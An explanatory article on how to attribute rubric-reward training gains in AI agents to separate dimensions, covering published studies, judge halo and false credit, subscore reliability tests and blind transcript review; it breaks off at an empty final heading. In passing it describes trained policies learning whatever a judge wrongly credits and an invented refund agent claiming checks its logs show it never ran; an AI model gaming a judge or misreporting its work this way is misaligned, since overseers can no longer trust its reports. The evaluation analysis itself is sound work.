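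The same paper gives a finer breakdown, by criterion, for an agent that improved without training. Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers by following a one-line instruction. A second model rewrote the instruction after seeing which of ten criteria the reviews had failed, and the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. But with the new, longer instruction, the share of reviews that met the conciseness criterion fell from 100% to 50%, and the model still made up details in 40–60% of its reviews.

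### Scores by kind of task

Surge AI, a company that sells training data and simulated work environments to AI developers, has published two of the most detailed accounts. In the first, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained another version of Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts written by the company's experts. The prompts imitate office work with many interlocking requirements, such as scheduling staff or drafting business letters. Each has 10 to 40 criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met, as judged by GPT-5-mini. On prompts held back from training, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%.

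The experts had labelled every criterion as explicit or implicit, and as objective or subjective. These labels would have made useful dimensions. A gain confined to explicit, objective criteria would mean something quite different from one that included the requirements users leave unstated. But Mehta and colleagues don't split the 15.5-point gain this way. The breakdown they publish concerns two other benchmarks, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Surge AI's announcement of the dataset gives the AdvancedIF results to two decimal places. All the figures are pass-all rates:

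| Benchmark | Category | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | Single message | 34.08 | 40.05 | +5.97 |
| | Instructions in the system prompt | 22.49 | 34.91 | +12.42 |
| | Context from earlier messages | 28.80 | 35.87 | +7.07 |
| | **Overall** | 28.15 | 36.60 | +8.45 |
| MultiChallenge | Remembering instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 | +22.1 |
| | Consistency with earlier replies | 33.5 | 44.0 | +10.5 |
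| | Remembering facts about the user | 59.5 | 65.3 | +5.8 |
| | **Overall** | 41.1 | 51.2 | +10.1 |

(A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the conversation starts.)

AdvancedIF's categories, like HealthBench's themes, are kinds of task, not aspects of the answers. Still, each task belongs to one category, so the overall rate is a weighted average of the category rates and the contribution identity applies. Surge AI doesn't give the weights, but only one set reproduces both overall rates: about 24.5% for single messages, 31% for system prompts and 44.5% for context from earlier messages. The single-message weight is consistent with the 402 single-message prompts that Rao and Callison-Burch used, about a quarter of the benchmark's roughly 1,600. With these weights, the three categories contribute roughly 1.5, 3.8 and 3.2 points. Context from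 earlier messages contributes almost as much as system prompts, despite a much smaller change in its rate, because it has more tasks.

Every training prompt was a single message, yet the largest gains came in tasks that depend on instructions given earlier. Mehta and colleagues suggest that both draw on the same skill, keeping track of many requirements, whether they arrive together or over several turns. They haven't tested this explanation, and the figures support it unevenly. The model passed a net 16% of the system-prompt tasks it would previously have failed and 29% of the tasks on remembering instructions, but only 10% of those on using context from earlier messages, barely above the 9% for single-message tasks.

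The published breakdown omits one of MultiChallenge's four categories. Mehta and colleagues say they chose the three that most directly test carrying instructions and context across turns. If the overall rate is a plain average of the four, the omitted category rose only from 47.8% to 49.8%. Such a small gain would support their explanation, because it would suggest that training specifically improved the skill the other three test.

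The gain on MultiChallenge is better evidence of transfer than the gain on AdvancedIF, because AdvancedIF is less independent of the training data. Surge AI says in its own post about the training that it helped Meta build AdvancedIF, although Mehta and colleagues describe the benchmark as independently designed, with different rubric authors. The training rubrics and AdvancedIF's rubrics may therefore share conventions about what a good answer looks like. All the results come from one training seed, and Mehta and colleagues advise readers to rely on the rough size of each change rather than its exact value.

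Surge AI's post also describes how the model's behaviour changed. The company ran each model four times on every MultiChallenge task and chose examples that the original model always failed and the trained model always passed. In one, a user asks for replies of no more than three sentences and, eight turns later, requests a complete guide to photographing the Milky Way. The original model writes a five-sentence list, while the trained model fits the guide into three sentences. In another, the model correctly places the volcano Olympus Mons on Mars, and the user later says it is on Venus. The original model accepts the mistake, while the trained model corrects it.

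Four runs out of four is good evidence that the model changed on these tasks. But the post doesn't report how many tasks showed such a reversal, or how many showed the opposite one.

### Improvements found by reading transcripts

Surge AI's other study involves an agent much more like the refund agent. CoreCraft simulates customer support at an online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies, and 23 tools for working with them. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, an open model from Z.ai, on 1,000 of its tasks. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and a language model judged each final response against criteria specific to the task. The reward was the share of criteria met. After one pass through the tasks, the pass-all rate on 150 other tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

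That is a rise from about 38 tasks to 55. If the agent attempted each task once and the two sets of results were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 1 to 22 percentage points. A paired comparison would probably narrow this interval, but the paper doesn't report any interval.

Mehta and colleagues list four things that the criteria check: completeness, correctness, compliance with business rules, and format. They could have reported the share of criteria met in each group before and after training. Instead they compared transcripts of the two models on the same tasks and named three improvements:

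- The trained agent carries out long procedures in the right order. When checking a computer build, it first finds that the motherboard doesn't fit the case, then recommends a new case and works out the new price. The original agent checked only some of the parts and gave its recommendations in the wrong order.
- It applies constraints more accurately. Asked for orders placed within 30 days after a support ticket, it compares the dates explicitly and leaves out earlier orders.
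- Its replies are better organised. An email about a delivery now includes the carrier, the expected date and what the customer should do next.

These improvements resemble dimensions, but they have no scores. Mehta and colleagues call the first the most significant, without saying how many transcripts they compared, how they selected them or how often each improvement appeared. The pass-all rate doesn't show whether the first improvement mattered most either. An agent that already followed the right procedure but left a required detail out of its email would turn a failure into a pass by improving the email alone. The 17 extra passes could therefore have come more from better replies than from better procedures.

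In the later ComplexConstraints paper, Surge AI's researchers go further and say the three improvements are consistent with a reward that can target several skills independently. But the reward was one number per attempt, and neither paper describes a training run with a group of criteria removed to see which skill stopped improving. The CoreCraft paper leaves experiments with simplified rubrics to future work.

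Mehta and colleagues also tested the agent on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks in 32 software applications, where its average pass rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. They report that it improved in most task categories, especially structured data and multi-step web work. But their table gives only the trained agent's scores. It passes 37.8% of data analysis and finance tasks and 8.3% of tasks in the note-taking application Notion, which could mean that training helped more with data analysis or that GLM 4.6 was already better at it.

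The average number of turns per Toolathlon task rose from 27.9 to 33.2. Mehta and colleagues interpret this as more thorough work, with extra calls to check or refine results. It could also mean that the agent repeats itself more. Counting repeated calls would help distinguish the two, and the logs should already contain the data.

### Coverage and pass rates

Scale AI, which also sells training data, ran a similar experiment with tool use. In Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, the company's researchers describe training Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks from their own dataset. The reward was the share of essential criteria met, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. They then tested the model on MCP Atlas, a benchmark in which an agent must find and combine tools such as databases, calendars and email:

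| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion coverage | 23.5 | 30.4 | +6.9 | +29% |
| Pass rate at a threshold of 0.50 | 15.8 | 31.9 | +16.1 | +102% |
| Pass rate at a threshold of 0.75 | 7.7 | 17.3 | +9.6 | +125% |

Dumitru and colleagues describe coverage as the share of criteria that the agent addresses at all. Because pass rates rose more than coverage, they conclude that the agent also meets the criteria to a higher standard. This conclusion is doubtful because the judge they describe marks each criterion as a pass or a fail, with no separate mark for quality. The pass rates are probably the share of tasks on which coverage reached 50% or 75%. If so, all three rows summarise the same scores.

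A pass rate with a threshold can rise much faster than average coverage. If 16 tasks out of 100 go from 40% of criteria met to 50% and the rest stay the same, the pass rate at 0.50 rises by 16 points but average coverage rises by only 1.6. The change on MCP Atlas was more substantial than that. Still, unless the agent got worse at other tasks, it must have already met some of the criteria on some of the tasks it newly passed. If the additional 16.1% of tasks had all started at zero, they would have raised average coverage by at least 8 points, which is more than the whole increase. "More than doubled" is a fair description of the pass rates, but 29% better describes the increase in the typical amount of work done correctly.

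The post includes a sample task about billing complaints and prints seven of its 47 criteria, each with a category. The sample attempt passes the two criteria on choosing a tool and constructing a query, but fails the other five, four on multi-step planning and one on the correct answer. An agent can therefore earn some coverage by starting the task sensibly, even if it fails the rest. Scores by category would show whether training produced more correct answers or only better first steps, but Dumitru and colleagues don't report them. They acknowledge that their rubrics mix rewards for process and outcome.

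They do describe three changes in behaviour, again without counts. The trained agent chooses more suitable tools, makes fewer failed or repeated calls, and usually declares that it has finished, while the original often reached the step limit. The third change might explain a good part of the gain. An agent that runs out of steps before answering will fail any criterion that requires an answer, so learning to stop in time could raise its score on many tasks, even if its searches were no better.

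Dumitru and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality of their dataset, and they invite readers to contact them about it. But they report no training run on a different dataset, so the results don't show how much of the gains came from this data in particular rather than from training on tool use in general.

### Other breakdowns from 2026

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) compared two ways of training a chat model, Qwen2.5-32B, with rubrics. Training on the original questions raised the model's average score on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning from 56.41 to 58.08. Training after rewriting vague questions as specific scenarios, for which it is easier to write precise criteria, raised the score from 56.41 to 62.72. About three quarters of the larger gain therefore depended on rewriting the questions and their criteria.

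Zhang and colleagues break down the gain by question type and by rubric dimension. The model gained 12.6 points on open-ended writing tasks in a Chinese legal test and 10.7 on requests for advice, but only 3.2 on case analysis, which relies more on legal knowledge. Most of the gain came from rubric criteria on reasoning. Criteria on extracting information and on safety changed less because the model already met most of them. In any such breakdown, a dimension that starts at 95% can contribute at most five points times its weight, so a small contribution doesn't mean that the training signal for it was weak. The model also lost 1.7 points on IFEval, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a trade-off between strict formatting and the quality of answers.

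The reward for an agent from Microsoft Research would suit a breakdown even better. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues, 2026) divides the criteria for each task into four categories: completing the task, choosing appropriate tools, basing claims on what the tools returned, and giving the tools accurate parameters. The reward is a weighted sum of the four category scores, with the same weights for all attempts at a task, so the contribution identity applies as it does to the refund rubric.

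Papers on agents that search the web and write research reports differ in whether they break scores down by dimension. *Dr.Credit* (2026) assigns credit to individual searches and page visits during training, but its evaluation uses one overall score for each of four test sets. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives separate scores for dimensions such as comprehensiveness, instruction following and readability. It compares several sources of rubrics for training, and the same source scores best on every dimension. When all the scores move together like this, the breakdown adds little information beyond the total score. The reports may have improved in every respect, or a halo effect may have raised all the scores.

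*Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) includes an experiment that the Surge AI and Scale AI studies lack. It trains a research agent's planner on a reward with several components, then repeats the training with one component left out each time. Removing the component that rewards covering the rubric's points lowered scores most on a test that itself grades coverage. Removing the component that rewards connecting pieces of evidence led to simpler plans and worse final answers. These comparisons give some evidence of what caused the gain, while a table of scores by dimension only shows how the gain is distributed.

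Researchers can also split a gain by behaviour, without a rubric. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studies models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image before answering a question about it. It separates the questions that the tool helps a model answer from those that the model gets wrong because it used the tool. Training mostly reduced the harm from tool calls, and did less to help with questions that the models couldn't answer unaided. But this harm also fell when one model, Qwen2.5-VL, trained without access to the tool, mainly because it stopped making calls. The same improvement in a score can therefore come from using a tool more carefully or from hardly using it at all.

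### What the reports leave out

Surge AI and Scale AI calculated their rewards from verdicts on separate criteria, so they could have published the share of criteria met in each category with little extra work. For CoreCraft, a table with four rows would be enough to show the number of criteria in each group and the percentage met on the same 150 tasks before and after training.

The published breakdowns also largely omit tasks on which the model got worse. Every example from the Surge AI and Scale AI studies shows an improvement, but a net gain usually includes some losses. With Rao and Callison-Burch's second judge, scores rose on 25 of the 81 prompts, stayed the same on 38 and fell on 18. CoreCraft's 17 extra passes could be 17 gains and no losses, or 30 gains and 13 losses. The difference matters to a shop deciding whether to replace its current agent, especially if the losses include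 refunds that the old agent handled correctly.

Surge AI gives no margin of error for any of its category scores. *Rubricon* (2026), which compares two sets of automatically written rubrics as training rewards, uses a procedure that would supply one. It samples three answers to each held-out medical prompt at every evaluated checkpoint, scores them on criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench, and reports a paired 95% bootstrap interval for the difference between the two trained models. That interval is for the overall score, but the same answers and verdicts would also give one for each of HealthBench's five axes.

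Such an interval would still not cover variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues' results on the three reasoning tests come from a single run, as do those for ComplexConstraints.

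## Whether the dimensions can be measured separately

A breakdown by dimension is useful only if the judge can tell the dimensions apart and score each one reliably. Suppose training makes the refund agent more courteous and changes nothing else. If the judge also gives courteous replies higher scores for completeness, the breakdown will show two improvements instead of one.

### Halo effects in language-model judges

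Such an error is an example of the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. Researchers who study language-model judges also use the term *criterion conflation* for any mixing of criteria, including mixing caused by overlapping criteria.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests language models for halo by having them rate one attribute of an asset with or without a flattering or unflattering description of an unrelated attribute. A shift in the rating indicates halo. A developer could test the refund judge in the same way by collecting replies that don't say when the money will arrive, writing a warmer version of each without adding any information, and checking whether the judge more often credits the warmer versions with giving an arrival date.

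This is better evidence than a correlation between dimensions, because a capable agent tends to do well on all of them. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria rose and fell together across 210 attempts, and even the least related pair, correct facts and usable format, had a correlation of 0.45. The study still found that each criterion added something to the decision to accept or reject the work.

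*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher correlations on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests in which a judge compares two models' answers. Four language models served as judges, and each rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style and gave an overall verdict in the same response. The rank correlations between criteria were above 0.93 for most pairs, so reporting the five criteria separately would mostly have repeated one score.

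Some of this correlation probably has causes other than halo. The models compared ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and with models this unequal, even a perfect judge would score the stronger one higher on nearly every criterion. The criteria also overlap. Feuer and colleagues define correctness to include following instructions about style and format, and they tell the judge that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) forbids such overlaps in its rubrics because they would penalize an answer twice for one error.

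Feuer and colleagues also measured how well the five criterion scores predict the judge's overall verdict. The scores left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. These figures also need care, because the judges were told to weigh the criteria differently for each request, which a single regression can't fully capture. In addition, the researchers recorded a tie whenever they couldn't extract a verdict, which happened in about 13% of DeepSeek's judgments in the setting with the worst result.

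The refund agent's weighted total avoids this second problem because the developer calculates it from the verdicts. But a developer who rewards the policy with one holistic rating and also asks the judge for dimension scores can't assume those scores explain the rating.

### One call per criterion

Autorubric's remedy is to use a separate request for each criterion, so the judge can't see its verdict on courtesy when it decides whether the reply states the amount. But it still reads the whole reply each time, so the tone can influence its decision.

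*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of 12 language models grading school essays, tests the remedy most directly. One set of essays came from Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which scores five competencies. To estimate halo, Sunkavalli modeled the scores using each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and each competency's difficulty, then measured how strongly the unexplained parts of a judge's five scores correlated. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, the median correlation fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. Sunkavalli added this test after the planned study and labels it exploratory.

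Human graders show halo too. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that language models might show more of it than trained human graders, but a second comparison, on the same essays and traits, found no credible evidence that they do. The estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. The same human graders had halo values between 0.00 and 0.26 in one analysis and between 0.36 and 0.59 in another, so halo figures from different studies can't be meaningfully compared.

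Feuer and colleagues also scored correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed dramatically but the ranking of models stayed much the same, so they concluded that scoring the dimensions together didn't cause the problems they found. The ranking is a weak test of this, because a judge could become much better at separating correctness from style and still put GPT-4 above OPT-125m on both.

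Less halo also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate verdicts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three language-model judges on about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. They compared the verdicts with human labels on nine datasets, for 27 comparisons between the two methods. Accuracy clearly differed in only four, two favouring each method. After correction for multiple tests, only the two favouring the single call remained significant.

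Both of those came from essays by learners of English. In one of them, reading the whole rubric raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points overall. That average can mislead, because accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

The two methods also gave different verdicts on 12% to 24% of the combinations, depending on the judge. When the researchers repeated a sample of the whole-rubric requests, 7% to 14% of the verdicts changed. Developers therefore shouldn't score one checkpoint with separate calls and another with a single call. Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. That seems a reasonable price for a breakdown, which depends more on distinct dimensions than the total does.

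### Reliability differs between criteria

Judges also find some criteria harder than others. In their Autorubric paper, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three research agents on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 yes-or-no criteria. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. To allow for agreement by luck, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa,

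$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each judge gave its usual share of passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.53, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement.

The judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth. A dimension made up of critical-analysis criteria would therefore be much noisier than one made up of the same number of listing criteria.

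Kappa here measures agreement between two language models, which can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models* examined cases where Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written reasoning, was confidently wrong. The language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. Adding a second judge is therefore a poor substitute for checking some verdicts by hand.

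An average can also hide errors that run in one direction. Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, partly to catch judges that rely on a general impression. It includes replies that are factually wrong but read naturally. On reply length, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 81% of the time overall, but it matched 70% of the "too short" labels and only 14% of the "too long" ones. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so the exact figures may not carry over to real customers. The refund rubric avoids these length errors because a program can check its 120-word limit.

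Judges do better when the rubric contains the answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a strong model turns an exam into a rubric once, and cheaper models then grade the answers. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in scores, but without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. In Sunkavalli's essay study, where the judges had general descriptions of the competencies, differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variance. The *Arabic Cultural* study found that judges differed systematically from human experts on criteria that leave the cultural requirement implicit. For the refund agent, judges should find it easy to assess "the reply states the amount" if the criterion gives the amount, but harder to assess "the reply is courteous."

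### Haberman's test for subscores

Exam boards had to decide when to report separate scores long before AI developers did. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, say a subscore isn't worth reporting if it is too unreliable to believe or if the total already contains its information. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, had already combined these two conditions into one criterion.

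Haberman's test relies on the *true score*, the average a candidate would get over endless equivalent versions of the exam. The *reliability* of an observed score is the share of its variance that comes from differences in true scores; the rest is error. The test compares how well the observed subscore and the observed total predict the true subscore. It measures accuracy by the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which is 0 if the prediction is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 if it is perfect.

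For the subscore, this reduction equals its reliability, $r_s$. For the total, it equals $\rho^2 r_x$, where $r_x$ is the reliability of the total and $\rho$ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The subscore therefore adds value, as Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, also states the rule, only if

$$r_s > \rho^2 r_x$$

Suppose that, across many attempts by the refund agent, completeness has a reliability of 0.60, the total has a reliability of 0.85, and their true scores correlate at 0.90. Predicting true completeness from the total gives a proportional reduction in mean squared error of 0.90² × 0.85 = 0.69, compared with 0.60 when predicting it from the completeness score. The total is therefore a better guide to how complete a particular reply is than the completeness score alone. A prediction that combines the two, which Haberman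 also considers, may be better than either.

The developers could improve the completeness score by adding criteria. A third criterion as good as the existing two would raise the score's reliability from 0.60 to about 0.69, roughly level with the total. They could instead make the dimension more distinct. If the true-score correlation were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the total's figure would be only 0.64 × 0.85 = 0.54, and the existing completeness score, at 0.60, would pass.

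Halo can distort the reliability estimates used in the test. Developers often estimate a dimension's reliability from how strongly its criteria agree, so if a pleasant tone raises the verdicts on both completeness criteria, the dimension will look more reliable than it is. Judging the same replies repeatedly doesn't solve this. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made a judge's scores more stable but not accurate, because the judge kept making the same errors.

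### From scores to gains

Haberman's test deals with differences between attempts at one point in time. Explaining what training changed requires comparing two checkpoints, so the test's three quantities must describe gains: the reliability of the dimension's gain, the reliability of the total's gain, and the correlation between the two true gains.

Gains on individual tasks are usually less reliable than the scores behind them. If the early and late scores have the same variance and the same reliability $r$, and correlate at $c$ across tasks, the reliability of the gain is

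$$r_{\text{gain}} = \frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

Subtracting the early score from the later one removes most of what the two share, including the difficulty of the task, but keeps the errors in both. If a dimension's scores have a reliability of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.50 between checkpoints, the reliability of the gain is only 0.20. For the total score, with a reliability of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.75, it is 0.40.

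Whether the dimension score passes the test still depends on how closely its true gain correlates with the total's. If completeness improves on the same tasks as everything else, and the true gains correlate at 0.90, the gain in the total reduces the error by 0.81 × 0.40 = 0.32, more than the dimension's 0.20. But training often changes dimensions in different directions, as when the refund agent became more complete and less careful about identity checks. If the correlation is 0.50, the gain in the total reduces the error by only 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, which is less than 0.20, so the dimension score passes. A dimension that looks redundant when developers compare attempts may therefore be worth reporting when they compare checkpoints.

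These figures concern the gain on a single task, such as whether completeness improved in the headphones case. Developers more often want the average gain over all tasks. The random error in that average shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and the paired standard error measures how much remains. A high correlation between checkpoints makes the average gain more precise but the gain on each task less reliable. So a dimension can fail Haberman's test and still have a trustworthy average gain over several hundred tasks.

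Even so, many reported improvements are too small for this kind of scoring to detect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that when language models rate answers from 0 to 5, a difference must be at least 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the set of questions, to stand out from noise. The median improvement in the published results it collected was 0.28 points. Among ten current frontier models, differences between the models accounted for only 1.9–4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the paper's four sets of questions. Two checkpoints from one training run may be even more alike than these models.

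### False credit

More tasks don't help if the judge makes more mistakes in the agent's favour at one checkpoint than at the other. Let $p$ be the true share of attempts that meet a criterion, $h$ the share of those successes that the judge credits, and $f$ the share of failures that it credits by mistake, which is the rate of *false credit*. The observed rate is

$$o = hp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose one criterion is that the reply says when the money will arrive, and half of the refund agent's replies meet it at both checkpoints. The judge credits 95% of those replies at each checkpoint. At the early checkpoint it also credits 10% of the replies that fail the criterion, so the observed rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.525. At the late checkpoint, more of the failing replies contain a vague phrase such as "very soon", and the judge credits 30% of all failing replies. The observed rate rises to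 0.475 + 0.150 = 0.625. The breakdown shows an improvement of ten percentage points, although customers are no more likely to learn when their money will arrive.

With a prime marking the values at the late checkpoint, the change in the observed rate is

$$o' - o = (h-f)(p'-p) + p'(h'-h) + (1-p')(f'-f)$$

The first term is the real change, reduced by the judge's errors. The second term reflects a change in how many successes the judge recognises, and the third reflects a change in false credit. In the example, only the third term is non-zero, and it equals 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

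If the judge's error rates stay the same, the last two terms vanish, and the judge can't report a gain where there was none. But $h - f$ differs between criteria, so the judge's errors shrink some changes much more than others. A judge that credits 95% of successes and 10% of failures would report a real gain of ten points as 8.5. The CHARM-100 figures imply much greater shrinkage for reply length. If a judge notices only 14% of overlong replies and never objects to a reply of the right length, a 30-point increase in overlong replies would lower the length score by only about four points. If training made the agent both more thorough and more long-winded, the breakdown would therefore show most of the improvement in thoroughness but hardly any of the increase in overlong replies.

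Random errors have a similar effect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeating a judgment changed the outcome for 13.6% of questions on average. For a yes-or-no criterion with errors equally likely in both directions, this would mean about 7% of verdicts are wrong by chance and real gains appear about 15% too small.

A judge's error rates probably differ across agents. On ResearcherBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored all three research agents higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but by very different amounts. Gemini gave OpenAI's agent 0.771 and Grok's 0.618, while Claude gave them 0.620 and 0.579. OpenAI's lead was therefore 0.153 with Gemini and 0.041 with Claude, although both judges used the same criteria. At least one judge's errors must have depended on which agent it was grading. Training can also make a judge's error rates differ between two checkpoints of one agent, especially when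 the policy learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly scores as success.

Halo is one way this can happen. Suppose the judge wrongly gives credit for a date to 10% of plain replies that lack one and 30% of well-presented replies that lack one, and training raises the share of well-presented replies from 60% to 95%. If presentation is unrelated to whether the reply gives a date, the overall rate of false credit rises from 22% to 29%. If half the replies lack a date both before and after training, the criterion's score rises by 3.5 points. The breakdown would show this as an improvement in completeness, although the replies improved only in format and tone.

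The choice of judge and prompt also affects how lenient the grading is. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models judge whether the answers in 600 question-and-answer pairs were correct. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, although overall accuracy seldom changed much. Developers should therefore use the same judge and prompt for both checkpoints, but false credit may still change if the replies have changed.

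To check for it, people who can't see the judge's verdicts need to grade a random sample of attempts from each checkpoint. The developers can then estimate $h$ and $f$ and recover the true rate:

$$p = \frac{o - f}{h - f}$$

For the late checkpoint in the example, this gives (0.625 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 0.50, which is correct. Each checkpoint needs its own estimated error rates, because applying the early rates to the late checkpoint would give an estimated true rate of 0.525/0.85 = 0.62, and the correction would make the false gain larger.

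Checking about 200 attempts per checkpoint would give around 100 true failures in each sample, enough to distinguish a false-credit rate of 10% from 30%, but not from 15%. Grading ten criteria on 400 attempts is a lot of work, so the developers could start with the criteria that contribute most to the gain. They could also use programs to check criteria that need no judgment, such as the word limit and the refund amount.

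## From a gain on a dimension to the behaviour and its cause

When the refund agent's completeness score rises from 0.50 to 0.80, its developers may conclude that it has learned to tell customers more because the rubric rewarded this. That conclusion combines three claims: that the score rose, that the agent now behaves differently, and that a particular part of training caused the change.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that the score rose, the developers need verdicts on the same tasks at both checkpoints, a margin of error, and a judge whose error rates haven't changed. To show that the behaviour changed, they need to state what the agent now does, such as giving an arrival date in 70% of replies instead of 40%, and find it in the transcripts and logs, because different behaviours can earn the same verdict. To show the cause, they need at least one more training run. The early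 and late checkpoints differ in everything that training changed, so comparing them can't show that the weight on completeness was responsible.

### One behaviour, three contributions

In the invented breakdown, completeness contributed 0.060, format and tone 0.035, and tool use 0.018. These add up to 0.113, more than the net gain of 0.100, and they look like separate improvements. But they could all come from longer replies. Suppose the average reply grew from 30 words to 90, still within the limit of 120, and that these verdicts lie behind the dimension scores:

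| Dimension | Criterion | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The reply states the amount | 60% | 90% |
| | The reply says when the money will arrive | 40% | 70% |
| Format and tone | The reply is under 120 words | 100% | 98% |
| | The reply is courteous | 20% | 92% |
| Tool use | The agent opened the order before paying | 50% | 74% |
| | It made no needless calls to the payment system | 70% | 70% |

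A longer reply can include the amount, the date and an apology. It may also include a claim such as "I opened your order and checked the price before sending the refund." The judge should check this claim against the log, but a language model that reads both may accept the claim itself as proof. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened the order first in 50% of attempts at both checkpoints. Then the tool-use contribution is entirely false credit, but customers do benefit from the extra amounts and dates.

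### Comparing transcripts blind

The easiest way to look for a change in behaviour is to read what the two checkpoints did on the same tasks. The readers shouldn't know which checkpoint produced which transcript, because someone who expects an improvement will tend to find one. They should also see each pair in random order and write down the differences before they see any scores.

The developers should test the guesses from this first reading on other tasks. Suppose one reader notices that some replies explain the agent's steps. Other readers then look at 50 new pairs and choose the transcript that explains more. If they choose the late checkpoint's transcript 38 times, chance is a poor explanation (p < 0.001). Surge AI published no such tally for its paired CoreCraft transcripts.

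Blinding is rarely perfect, since readers may learn to recognise the late checkpoint by its longer replies. Fifty pairs are also too few to reveal rare behaviour. If training made the agent refund the wrong customer in 2% of attempts, the readers would see about one case. People also notice an odd sentence more easily than a missing identity check.

### Behaviours that the rubric never named

Readers' comments can also supply new measurements. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) turns free-form feedback into metrics. Someone watches an agent's attempt and comments on it, which takes less than five minutes. A language model breaks the comment into separate points and links each one to what the agent did. Another model groups similar points into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. A judge then marks every attempt as good, bad or not applicable on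 each metric.

Two measures show how well the metrics match the feedback. *Coverage* is the share of people's points that match one of the judge's marks, and *redundancy* is the share of the judge's marks that match nothing people said. The best coverage ranged from 60% on Sotopia, a set of simulated social interactions, to 88% on two sets of web tasks. Coverage was less than 5% lower on feedback that the method hadn't used to build the metrics.

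Zhu and colleagues compared their metrics with experts' failure categories. On the web benchmark WebVoyager, the experts had put 44% of failures under "navigation stuck". The new metrics divide these into poor recovery from errors, repeated actions, wrong turns and trouble with access barriers. They also cover poor search queries and weak final summaries, which the experts' list lacks. But the method missed errors in interpreting images, which the experts had found in a quarter of failures, because it uses only the agent's observable behaviour.

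The refund developers could collect comments on both checkpoints, hide the checkpoint labels, and build one set of metrics from all the comments. One metric might be "explains what it checked before paying", which the rubric never mentions. If the comments covered only late attempts, the metrics could easily miss things the agent had stopped doing. The developers should apply the metrics to new tasks, so that they don't test for a difference on the same transcripts where they first noticed it.

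These ratings still come from a language-model judge. Human reviewers fully accepted 92% of them on average, in samples of 40 from each of five data sets. Most of the original feedback came from five of the paper's authors, so actual customers might care about different things.

Zhu and colleagues also used their metrics to rewrite the prompt of an agent that plays a puzzle game, which raised its success rate by about 20%. They needed five metrics in the first stage, five more in the second and one more in the third, because the agent failed in new ways as it improved. A list of behaviours made from the early checkpoint can therefore miss behaviours that matter later. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a model on the metrics, so their experiments don't show how well the metrics would work as rewards.

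### Counting in the logs

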